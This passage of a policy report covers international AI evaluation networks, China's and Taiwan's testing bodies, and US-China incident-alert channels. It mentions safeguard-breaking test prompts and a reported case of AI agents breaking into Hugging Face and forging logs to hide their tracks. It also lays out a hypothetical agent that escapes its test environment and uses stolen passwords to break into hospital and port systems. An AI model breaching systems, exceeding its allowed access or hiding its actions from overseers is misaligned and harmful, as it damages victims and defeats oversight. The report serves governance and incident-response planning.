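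For the second round, in early 2025, institutes tested two published models in ten languages, including Mandarin, Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts designed to get the models to violate privacy, help with crimes, infringe copyright or abandon their safeguards. A second AI model graded the answers and people checked the grades. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the automatic grader both varied with the language and the type of harm. An institute that tested only in English, or trusted the grader without checking it, could therefore have judged a model safer than it was.

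The third round, published in July 2025, was about AI agents. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on cybersecurity. The institutes ran tasks from public benchmarks on both published and proprietary models. They were mainly studying how to test agents, so the report contains little about how safe the models were. Agents are harder to test than chatbots because they take many steps and may fail for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, an agent that never leaks a customer's address may have failed to open the file. An evaluator has to read the record of its actions to find out, as the members recommended in their February 2026 points.

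Members do not have to join every one of these rounds. The published reports on the second and third rounds list participants from every member except the United States. Members may also bring in other organisations, which can then do technical work for the network without being members of it. According to the Australian Department of Industry, four such organisations contributed to Australia's part of the third round, including a private security company and a university institute.

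### China's association

China introduced its counterpart to the foreign institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), at the Paris summit in February 2025. CnAISDA is a coalition of eight universities, laboratories and government-linked research bodies, with Tsinghua University as its hub. Its Chinese name includes the word "network". According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, in October 2025 it had no dedicated staff or budget of its own and wasn't ready to do significant testing or research itself. Its main job was to represent China abroad.

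Its members did test models, however. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based consultancy, had published results from testing Chinese and foreign models for severe risks. AI Frontiers reports that the laboratory used Inspect, free evaluation software from Britain's institute. A leading Chinese laboratory had therefore used British methods without any agreement between the two governments.

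Chinese testing has grown since then. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank in CnAISDA, has run a safety benchmark since April 2024. Its 2026 programme adds a test of how far AI can write code without human help, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. In July the authorities began building a state-led benchmark for problems such as data leaks and false answers (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

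That month CnAISDA also held a closed workshop on evaluation in Shanghai for more than 70 people. According to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, they included members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Korea, all of which belong to the network. Andrew Yao presented Tsinghua's work on automated evaluation, and participants discussed whether countries could recognise one another's safety standards.

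CnAISDA still describes itself as representing China, but it mainly convenes its members, who do the testing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that Beijing still has not clearly empowered any body to evaluate the risks of advanced AI, and that CnAISDA is one of many bodies with an interest in the subject. If the network admitted CnAISDA, the other members might get a well-connected representative who could not order a Chinese company to hand over a model. They would have less reason to complain than it seems, because Asia Society also finds that no single American agency is clearly responsible for model evaluation.

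### Taiwan's evaluation centre

Taiwan's digital ministry opened its AI Evaluation Center in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit. Representatives of Meta and Microsoft attended the launch, according to Taipei Tech's *2023 Ministry of Digital Affairs launches AI product and system evaluation center* (2023). A committee sets the centre's policy, and a technical group reviews its methods.

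By the end of 2025 the centre had tested 90 products and models that companies submitted and 77 open-source models it chose from major international developers, according to a 2026 report from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. It planned to bring its tests of open-source models to 145 during 2026. In August the digital minister, Lin Yi-ching, said the centre had assessed 163 language models, Taiwan News reported. If the 145 and 163 figures count the same thing, the centre passed its 2026 target four months early.

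The number of tests is a poor measure of how ready the centre is for work on severe risks. Lin said the tests judge how well a model understands traditional Chinese and Taiwanese society, and whether it fits Taiwan's values. Some questions come from the university entrance examination. The centre's wider framework also covers safety, fairness and accuracy, but its published work is far from the tests of hacking or biological knowledge that the British institute runs. The centre could contribute most on languages. The network's second round covered ten languages but not Taiwanese Hokkien, which millions of people in Taiwan speak.

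The centre already works with part of a network member, the French public laboratory LNE. The two have studied how well models understand dialects and proverbs, and plan to publish the results together. LNE (2025) is one of four bodies that make up INESIA, France's institute in the network, and says it has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems. It is also France's national measurement institute, so it and Taiwan's measurement laboratory both already belong to the 1999 arrangement. The Taiwanese ministry also lists NIST among its links, but gives no details of joint work.

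### Three routes into the network

The network could admit each outsider as a full member, create an associate status for it, or invite it to one testing round. The table compares these options by what each side would have to concede, what the newcomer could do, and how easily it could lose its place.

| Route | Main concessions | Powers gained | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA as full member | Washington sits with a body it set out to counter; Beijing opens its testers' methods to questions | Help write guides, choose test subjects and decide on new members | Members stop inviting it, or the United States leaves |
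| Taiwan's centre as full member | Ten members risk retaliation from Beijing; Taipei probably accepts "Chinese Taipei" | The same | Members stop inviting it under pressure |
| CnAISDA as associate | Beijing accepts a lower rank than Kenya's | See and comment on drafts, and join tests | The written term expires |
| Taiwan's centre as associate | Taipei gives up a vote; members risk a milder protest | The same | The written term expires |
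| CnAISDA in one round | A Chinese laboratory publishes results that others can check | Help design one test and learn from the others' methods | The round ends |
| Taiwan's centre in one round | One member acts as sponsor and lists the centre by its own name | The same | The round ends |

Full membership would bring the most influence, but neither China nor Taiwan is likely to get it soon. American policy is the obstacle for China. Taiwan would need nine governments and the European Union each to accept the risk of Chinese retaliation, and Kenya, for example, has little to gain from doing so. Taiwan meets one formal condition better than China does, because NIST describes the members as government bodies and Taiwan's centre is one, while CnAISDA is a coalition.

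Associate status has the strongest precedent for Taiwan, because Beijing already tolerates Taiwan as an associate under the Metre Convention on measurement. It would suit China poorly. China is a full member of that convention and would probably regard a junior seat in a British-coordinated group as an insult. The group would also have to create the status, and its members would need to agree on what associates could see.

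Inviting a newcomer to a single testing round requires the least commitment from everyone. The United States stayed out of two rounds and could do so again if it did not want to work with a Chinese laboratory. The newcomer would gain little lasting influence, and nobody would owe it an invitation to the next round. But no government could take back what the newcomer had learned, and the newcomer's results would stay in the published report.

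### What a shared test gives away

The main objection to letting rivals into the network is that tests contain valuable information. A report that explains how British testers broke a model's safeguards would help criminals do the same. A company that obtained the questions could train its model to answer them well without making it safer. Methods for drawing out a model's full abilities could also help a rival get more from its own models, including for hacking or weapons research.

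The network's members are cautious about sharing sensitive test details even with each other. In its essay for the Seoul meeting, Canada's institute argued for openness about a test's purpose and method but for withholding sensitive details, such as questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, data for cyberattack tests, and successful ways around safeguards (UK AISI). If close partners should not exchange this material freely, they certainly should not give it to an institute in Beijing. Taiwan is a friendlier partner for most members, but it too would have to show that it could protect secrets, and Chinese intelligence services target it heavily.

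The objection is much weaker against the network's joint work so far. Both models in the second round were open to anyone, and the tasks in the third came from public benchmarks. The best-practice guide and Inspect are also public. A Chinese laboratory that joined a similar round would get little technical information that it could not already download. But it would gain practice in working with the other institutes, and they would learn how Chinese testers reach their results.

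Some of the harder cases have partial solutions. Institutes can agree on the type of question and the scoring rules, write their own secret questions, and share only their scores. An institute with easier questions would report better results, so everyone would also need to run a small common set of public questions to see how their scores compared. For dangerous subjects, they could compare methods on a harmless substitute, such as a difficult but safe chemistry procedure. Governments would still not learn what each other's most secret tests had found.

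An institute may also report the results its government wants. Others can expose a false score by repeating the test if the model is published, but not if it is proprietary, because the company decides who has access. Joint rounds with rivals should therefore use only published models, at least until each side has seen the other's work over several rounds.

This leaves out much of what matters most for safety, including the newest proprietary models and tests for weapons knowledge. A new American process for evaluating cyber abilities is classified, according to Asia Society. But a shared method would still be useful. If a Chinese developer announced that its model had passed a test for biological risks, a foreign official who knew how Chinese institutes scored such tests could ask better questions about the claim. In the newsletter AI Safety in China, a Tsinghua expert proposed technical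 exchanges on safety evaluation for similar reasons. She called a sweeping framework between the two countries "unrealistic" and preferred narrow subjects where their interests overlap.

### A round with both outsiders

The evidence favours including Taiwan in single evaluation rounds first, then giving it written associate status. A suitable first round would test whether AI agents help with online fraud in several languages, because governments on both sides of the Taiwan Strait want to reduce fraud and the tasks would reveal no military secrets.

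Suppose Singapore leads the round. France brings in Taiwan's centre through LNE, as Australia brought in its outside organisations, and CnAISDA nominates the Shanghai AI Laboratory. CnAISDA should avoid nominating another of its members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, because the United States put the academy on a trade blacklist in March 2025 and American testers would need legal advice before working with it. Every institute downloads the same published model and checks the file's digital fingerprint to confirm that nobody has altered it. Each gives an agent the same 400 tasks and sends its results to Singapore before seeing the others'.

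Taiwan's centre finds that the agent completes the fraud in 45 percent of the tasks, while the Shanghai laboratory finds 30 percent. If the attempts are independent, the margin of error on this difference is about seven percentage points at 95 percent confidence. The gap is 15 points, so the two institutes must have done something differently. Their records show that the Taiwanese testers let the agent try again after an error and the Shanghai testers did not. Neither result is wrong, but one measures success with retries and the other without, and the institutes can now agree to report both. As with the gauge block, they can find the cause without anyone deciding who represents China.

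A gauge block has one length, but a model's score depends on how hard the tester tries. If every institute makes the same weak attempt, they will agree on a score that is too low. The report should therefore publish the best score alongside the average, and explain how the testers got the best one.

The organisers would also have to keep politics out of the test questions. Taiwan's centre tests whether models fit Taiwan's values, and Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In a 2025 evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the American centre counted how often its models repeated what the centre called Communist Party narratives. Each government can run such tests at home, but including a question about Taiwan's status in a joint test of an agent would end the round.

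The report on a joint testing round could list the participants by institute, in alphabetical order, with only a city after each name, such as "AI Evaluation Center, Taipei" and "Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, Shanghai". It would need one sentence stating that the results belong to the institutes and commit no government. Taipei would give up any mention of its government, and Beijing its preferred label, "Taiwan, China". If Beijing refused to let the Shanghai laboratory appear on the same list, the organisers could run the round with Taiwan alone and publish the tasks so that Chinese testers could repeat them later.

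After two or three successful rounds, the network could offer Taiwan's centre associate status for five years, which would let the centre comment on draft guides and join any test that did not use restricted material. Members should settle this before they consider full membership for China, because Beijing accepted a Taiwanese associate in measurement but might not accept one in a body that tests technology it considers a national security matter.

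## Incident channels: telling a rival that something has gone wrong

An incident channel is an agreed line for explaining an AI incident to a rival government. Institutes can take months over a joint test, but if an AI system is already breaking into computers abroad, its developer's government may have only hours to explain what is happening before the victims draw their own conclusions.

Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reports that in July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and forged logs to hide their tracks. If they had broken into a Chinese power grid instead, officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether it was an accident or an American attack.

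### What a channel needs

Officials need a definition of an incident to know when to call. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, propose defining one as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly or falls into the wrong hands, and endangers life or property so badly that it needs an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes slow problems, such as a model whose answers gradually get worse. Applying it takes judgement, because an agent that has copied itself to a foreign server may not have endangered anyone yet. *Incident reporting*, a sample scheme for the United States and China, includes a trigger that is easier to apply, the disruption of critical infrastructure for more than an hour, but by then a warning may come too late to prevent the damage.

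The channel also needs contacts who answer at any hour, understand the technology and can reach someone with authority. The contact can be an office instead of a government, like the contact point that Taiwan's disease control agency keeps with the WHO.

An agreed message format saves time and reduces translation errors. The sample scheme allows 48 hours for a short summary that describes the model, the nature of the failure, whether the developer has contained it, its impact and the planned follow-up. That deadline is reasonable for a full account but far too slow for a first warning about an agent that is still active.

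Governments then have to decide whether reporting is mandatory. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an association of AI developers, distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous and by mutual agreement, from incident reporting, in which a specific event triggers a formal notice to an authority, usually because a rule requires it. States have accepted such duties before. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for almost three days, until after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that obliges a state to notify any country a nuclear accident could affect. An AI equivalent would be harder to enforce, because neighbours can measure radiation whether or not anyone reports it, but they may never learn where a rogue agent came from.

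The sender also needs assurance that the recipient won't treat a warning as a confession. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for eleven days and demanded an apology. The American letter that ended the dispute included the words "very sorry" twice. Chinese state media reported it as an apology, but American officials denied that it was one. A government that expects such a dispute will consult its lawyers before sending a warning. A saving clause could state that a notice is not an admission of fault and that the recipient will not use it to justify sanctions or legal claims.

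No clause can stop the recipient of an incident report from learning something useful. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, who argued that AI talks would help Washington understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Chinese officials will keep remarks like this in mind when they decide how much to report.

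### Military lines, and calls that nobody took

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet diplomats in Washington handed urgent telegrams to a Western Union messenger. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) recounts that their ambassador later recalled hoping the man would not stop to chat with a girl on the way. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) reports that an American working paper proposed a direct link in December 1962, noting how easily one side could misread the other's behaviour. The link opened in August 1963. It connected a pair of teleprinters rather than telephones, so each side could write in its own language and the other had time to translate. Operators tested it every hour by sending passages of literature and other neutral text.

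The hotline's best use as an incident channel came in June 1967, during the Six-Day War, when Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship USS *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that the aircraft leaving an American carrier were going only to investigate. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, replied that he had passed this on to Egypt's president. The message explained flights that Soviet radar operators could see and might have misread, and it reached a third government that had no line to Washington.

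American and Soviet warships often followed each other closely, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships twice in two days. An agreement signed in May 1972 forbade simulated attacks on the other side's ships and required vessels to signal their intentions. The navies ran it themselves. They sent complaints through naval attachés, and officers met privately each year to review each incident. Serious incidents became less common, although relations between the two governments were also improving at the time. The reviews continued when relations became much worse in the 1980s, with one postponement in 1985 after a Soviet sentry shot dead an American officer in East Germany.

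The United States and China set up a hotline between their leaders in 1998 and a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008. The defence link appears to have helped in 2020. According to Ruhl, American officials learned that China's military feared a surprise attack, and General Mark Milley reportedly used the link to promise his counterpart that there would be none. But Elmgren and Koh list several failures. Calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and again after the Hainan collision. China also did not use the defence link when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023. Even in normal times, a call on that link requires 48 hours' notice.

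Some Chinese strategists argue that a dependable hotline would encourage American ships and aircraft to operate near China by making it safer. By that logic, ignoring calls helps discourage those operations. AI accidents are different, because neither government benefits if the other misunderstands one. But Beijing has also withdrawn from talks to show displeasure, and this could affect any channel. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in 2022, China cancelled several military dialogues, including the yearly talks on safety at sea.

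Those talks resumed in 2024. Officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 to review how both sides had followed their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). A separate working group on crisis communication had met only three times before its Washington meeting on 2 and 3 November, which Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) records.

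Exchanging routine messages seems to help a channel survive. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Mitigating Miscalculation* treats as a model the 1988 agreement under which Washington and Moscow notify each other of ballistic missile launches, because it has lasted through extreme political tension. Russia said it would keep sending the notices even when it suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023. Russia and China have had a similar agreement since 2009. A more ambitious plan, for a joint American and Russian centre to exchange launch data, failed over missile defence and mistrust.

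### Distress signals by satellite

In November 1979, agencies from the United States, the Soviet Union, Canada and France agreed to build a satellite system that would locate ships and aircraft in distress. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan a month later, but the agencies kept working. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in June 1982, and that September it helped rescuers find three people whose small plane had crashed in western Canada. The system, Cospas-Sarsat, has since contributed to the rescue of more than 60,000 people.

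An emergency beacon on a ship sends a short digital message containing a country code and the beacon's identity. A satellite relays the message through a ground station to a mission control centre, which locates the beacon and alerts the rescue service responsible for that area, without anyone having to write a sentence. The country codes come from the International Telecommunication Union, which lists Taiwan's as belonging to a province of China, but a duty officer sees only a number.

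The four governments turned the arrangement into a treaty in 1988 and opened it to other states. China takes part as a state, and the programme also admits two non-state organisations, Hong Kong's Marine Department and a Taiwanese company, the International Telecommunication Development Corporation. Control centres in Beijing, Hong Kong and Taipei belong to one regional group and exchange alerts through a hub in Japan, so Beijing and Taipei do not need an agreement with each other.

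An AI channel could copy the routing and the simple message, but governments could not be expected to report as candidly. Reporting a sinking ship does a government no harm, while reporting an escaped AI agent exposes its developer to blame.

### Computer emergency teams

Computer emergency response teams, which help organisations deal with hacking and malicious software, are closer to what AI needs. Hundreds of these teams, from governments, companies and universities, belong to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a worldwide association founded in 1990. They join under their own names. China's national team appears as CNCERT/CC, Hong Kong's as HKCERT and one of Taiwan's as TWCERT/CC, in which TW stands for Taiwan. The Taiwanese team did not have to rename itself to join.

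The regional network, APCERT, dates from 2003, and Japan's team runs its secretariat. Like APEC, it describes its members as teams from "economies" and lists the Chinese team under the People's Republic of China, the Hong Kong teams under Hong Kong and the Taiwanese teams under Chinese Taipei. The teams keep their own names, so a member with "Taiwan" in its title appears beside "Chinese Taipei". Chinese and Taiwanese teams have served together on the steering committee.

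APCERT holds a drill every year. The organisers write a scenario, such as a data breach or an attack through a software supplier, and send each team clues over several hours. Teams analyse the malicious code, identify the imaginary attackers' servers, ask foreign teams to shut them down, and warn the victims. Teams from China and Chinese Taipei have often taken part in the same drill. They practise the steps they would need to take if an AI agent escaped, and they know whom to contact.

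The teams also use a common system to protect information, the Traffic Light Protocol, which FIRST maintains. The sender labels each message to show who may read it, from red (only the named recipients) to clear (anyone). The protocol is not legally binding, but a team that ignores a label can expect to receive less information in future.

Politics can still interrupt this work. FIRST suspended Huawei's team in 2019 because of American export rules, and it suspended teams from Russia and Belarus in 2022. Since 2021 Chinese rules have restricted what people may tell foreign organisations about undisclosed software flaws, which could prevent a Chinese company from explaining how its agent got into a system. Emergency teams also mostly advise and usually cannot order a developer to switch off a model, and few have specialists in how AI agents behave.

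### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. A White House National Security Council official and a State Department technology envoy led the American delegation. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the other, with support from the science ministry, the internet regulator and other agencies.

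Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* attributes the mismatch to the two sides' different aims. Beijing saw the talks as another way to stabilise the overall relationship, as climate talks had been, while Washington saw them as a specialised discussion of risk. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, the Chinese objected to chip restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. Asia Society is more critical of the American side than most accounts, which describe the US delegates as technical experts. It argues that the channel lapsed after Trump returned to office mainly because both governments had staffed it with generalists rather than institutions that could evaluate advanced models.

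The next attempt began at the Beijing summit of May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced government talks on AI on 19 May, but the White House issued no matching statement at the time. Trump told Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails "when we are competing with each other". Bessent described a narrower aim, a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

Over the summer Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial dialogue with China, sounded out Chinese officials on American ideas, according to Chen. On 20 September Bessent, who was meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, proposed a system of incident alerts. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that Bessent kept chip export controls out of the proposal and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams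 hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive, and presented them as part of trade consultations.

The two governments' public messages differed. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that on 24 September China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI, while Trump posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ", the US Justice Department. Within two days each government had announced the dialogue and the incident channel, using its own name for the technology. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

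Agreeing to set up a channel left most of the work undone. A week later, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the alert system as a proposal Washington had yet to make. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the two sides had agreed to a direct channel for serious incidents and that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

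The governments had promised another exchange in November but had announced no separate date by the 17th, two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but afterwards he described the unwritten understanding on military decisions, which does not cover how the channel will work.

### Contacts and thresholds

The September announcements did not define an incident. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The governments may have settled some of this privately, but companies and foreign emergency teams would also need to know the details, since they would probably notice an incident first.

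The most likely American operators have different weaknesses. Bessent negotiated the channel, but Asia Society points out that the Treasury has a small staff and little experience with AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US body that tests models, has the expertise but cannot give companies orders. Elmgren and Koh would have the State Department lead with the center's support. The department already runs the American end of the nuclear notification system, which is staffed around the clock. They would pair it with China's foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. They prefer civilian agencies because military lines are usually the first that governments stop using in a dispute.

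They also want the channel to be voluntary and to exclude attacks that one government blames on the other. This keeps the scope manageable, but in the first hours nobody may know whether an incident is an attack. The rule would work better if it instead limited what senders may say, so that they report what a system is doing and leave blame for later.

Analysts in both countries favour starting small. Xiao, of Tsinghua University, proposes that the relevant agencies name emergency contact points and build more formal procedures as trust grows. This could start within weeks, because naming a duty officer does not require agreement on what an incident is. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, want a standing body modelled on the military talks about safety at sea, which would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set up notification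 procedures and review incidents. The reviews are the most valuable part of the plan, since the navies learned what their rules meant by arguing over real cases.

Both sides have doubts. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in EconoTimes, warns that without common criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. MacCarthy and Schonander think the next phase of talks cannot deliver a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines, though they would accept a promise to make contact when something urgent happens. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Chen, says Chinese officials worry that the United States does not regulate its most advanced models enough. To Beijing, an American promise to report incidents looks weak if American companies do not have to report them to their own government.

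### An agent loose in Taichung

Suppose a developer in Shanghai is testing an agent that looks for security flaws, and a wrong setting connects the test to the internet. The agent uses stolen passwords to rent servers from an American cloud company. From there it enters the booking system of a hospital in Taichung, Taiwan, and the network of a port operator in Malaysia. The developer notices six hours later.

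The hospital, the port and the cloud company need to know first, because the hospital and the port can disconnect their systems and the cloud company can shut down the servers. The governments of Malaysia and Taiwan need to know in case the agent reaches other systems. Washington needs to know because the attack seems to come from American machines, and Beijing because its developer is responsible.

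The developer should tell China's internet regulator and CNCERT/CC. The Chinese team could then send one notice to its counterparts, TWCERT/CC in Taiwan, MyCERT in Malaysia and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency:

> An AI agent left a test environment at 02:10 UTC and is still active. It is using the servers listed below to enter the systems listed below. The developer did not intend this. To stop it, block these addresses and cancel these passwords. A duty officer is available at any hour. This notice admits no liability and expresses no position on any other matter.

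The notice identifies systems by their network addresses, so the sender does not have to say which country Taichung is in. The teams appear under the names they already use in FIRST. If Beijing would not let CNCERT/CC write to a Taiwanese team individually, the Chinese team could send the notice to every member of APCERT.

Over a government hotline, Beijing could tell Washington that the traffic from American servers was not a Chinese attack, which no emergency team could say with the same authority. But Beijing has no working official line to Taipei. The agencies in charge of cross-strait relations opened a hotline at the end of 2015, and Taipei says Beijing stopped answering it in 2016. Washington would have to pass the warning to Taipei through its representative office, as Kosygin passed Johnson's message to Egypt. Beijing would dislike using a foreign government as a go-between on a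 matter it considers internal, and might leave Taiwan out of the message.

A neutral clearing house could accept reports from any registered developer or emergency team, remove the sender's name on request and forward the warning. A country such as Singapore or Switzerland might run it. An analyst interviewed by the Institute for Security and Technology (2024) said that China prefers private, direct channels in a crisis and turns to third parties when it has no such channels. If so, Beijing would have little reason to use a clearing house for messages to Washington, but might use one for messages to Taipei.

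| Route | Who tells Taiwan | Name for Taiwan's side | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government hotline | Washington, after hearing from Beijing | None needed in Beijing's message | Can say with authority that an incident is not an attack | Beijing may omit Taiwan or stop answering |
| Network of technical teams | CNCERT/CC, directly or through a general notice | TWCERT/CC | Quick, with contacts who already train together | Cannot speak for a government or command a developer |
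| Neutral clearing house | Its duty officer | The team's registered name | Can protect the sender's identity | Does not exist yet, and would hold secrets that spies want |

CNCERT/CC should send its notice through the technical network first, because the victims can act on it immediately, and the official message to Washington should follow over the hotline within the hour. A clearing house would add a step and another place from which information could leak, so it is worth building only if Beijing forbids its team to contact Taiwan's.

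The problem would be smaller if the agent escaped from a laboratory in California. Washington could call Beijing on the new channel and Taipei through its representative office, so nobody would have to send a message across the Taiwan Strait. If the developer were Taiwanese and the victim a hospital in Shanghai, TWCERT/CC would have to write to CNCERT/CC, where staff might not be free to reply. APCERT could test this by making an escaped AI agent the scenario of its next annual drill, with a Taiwanese company as the fictional developer.
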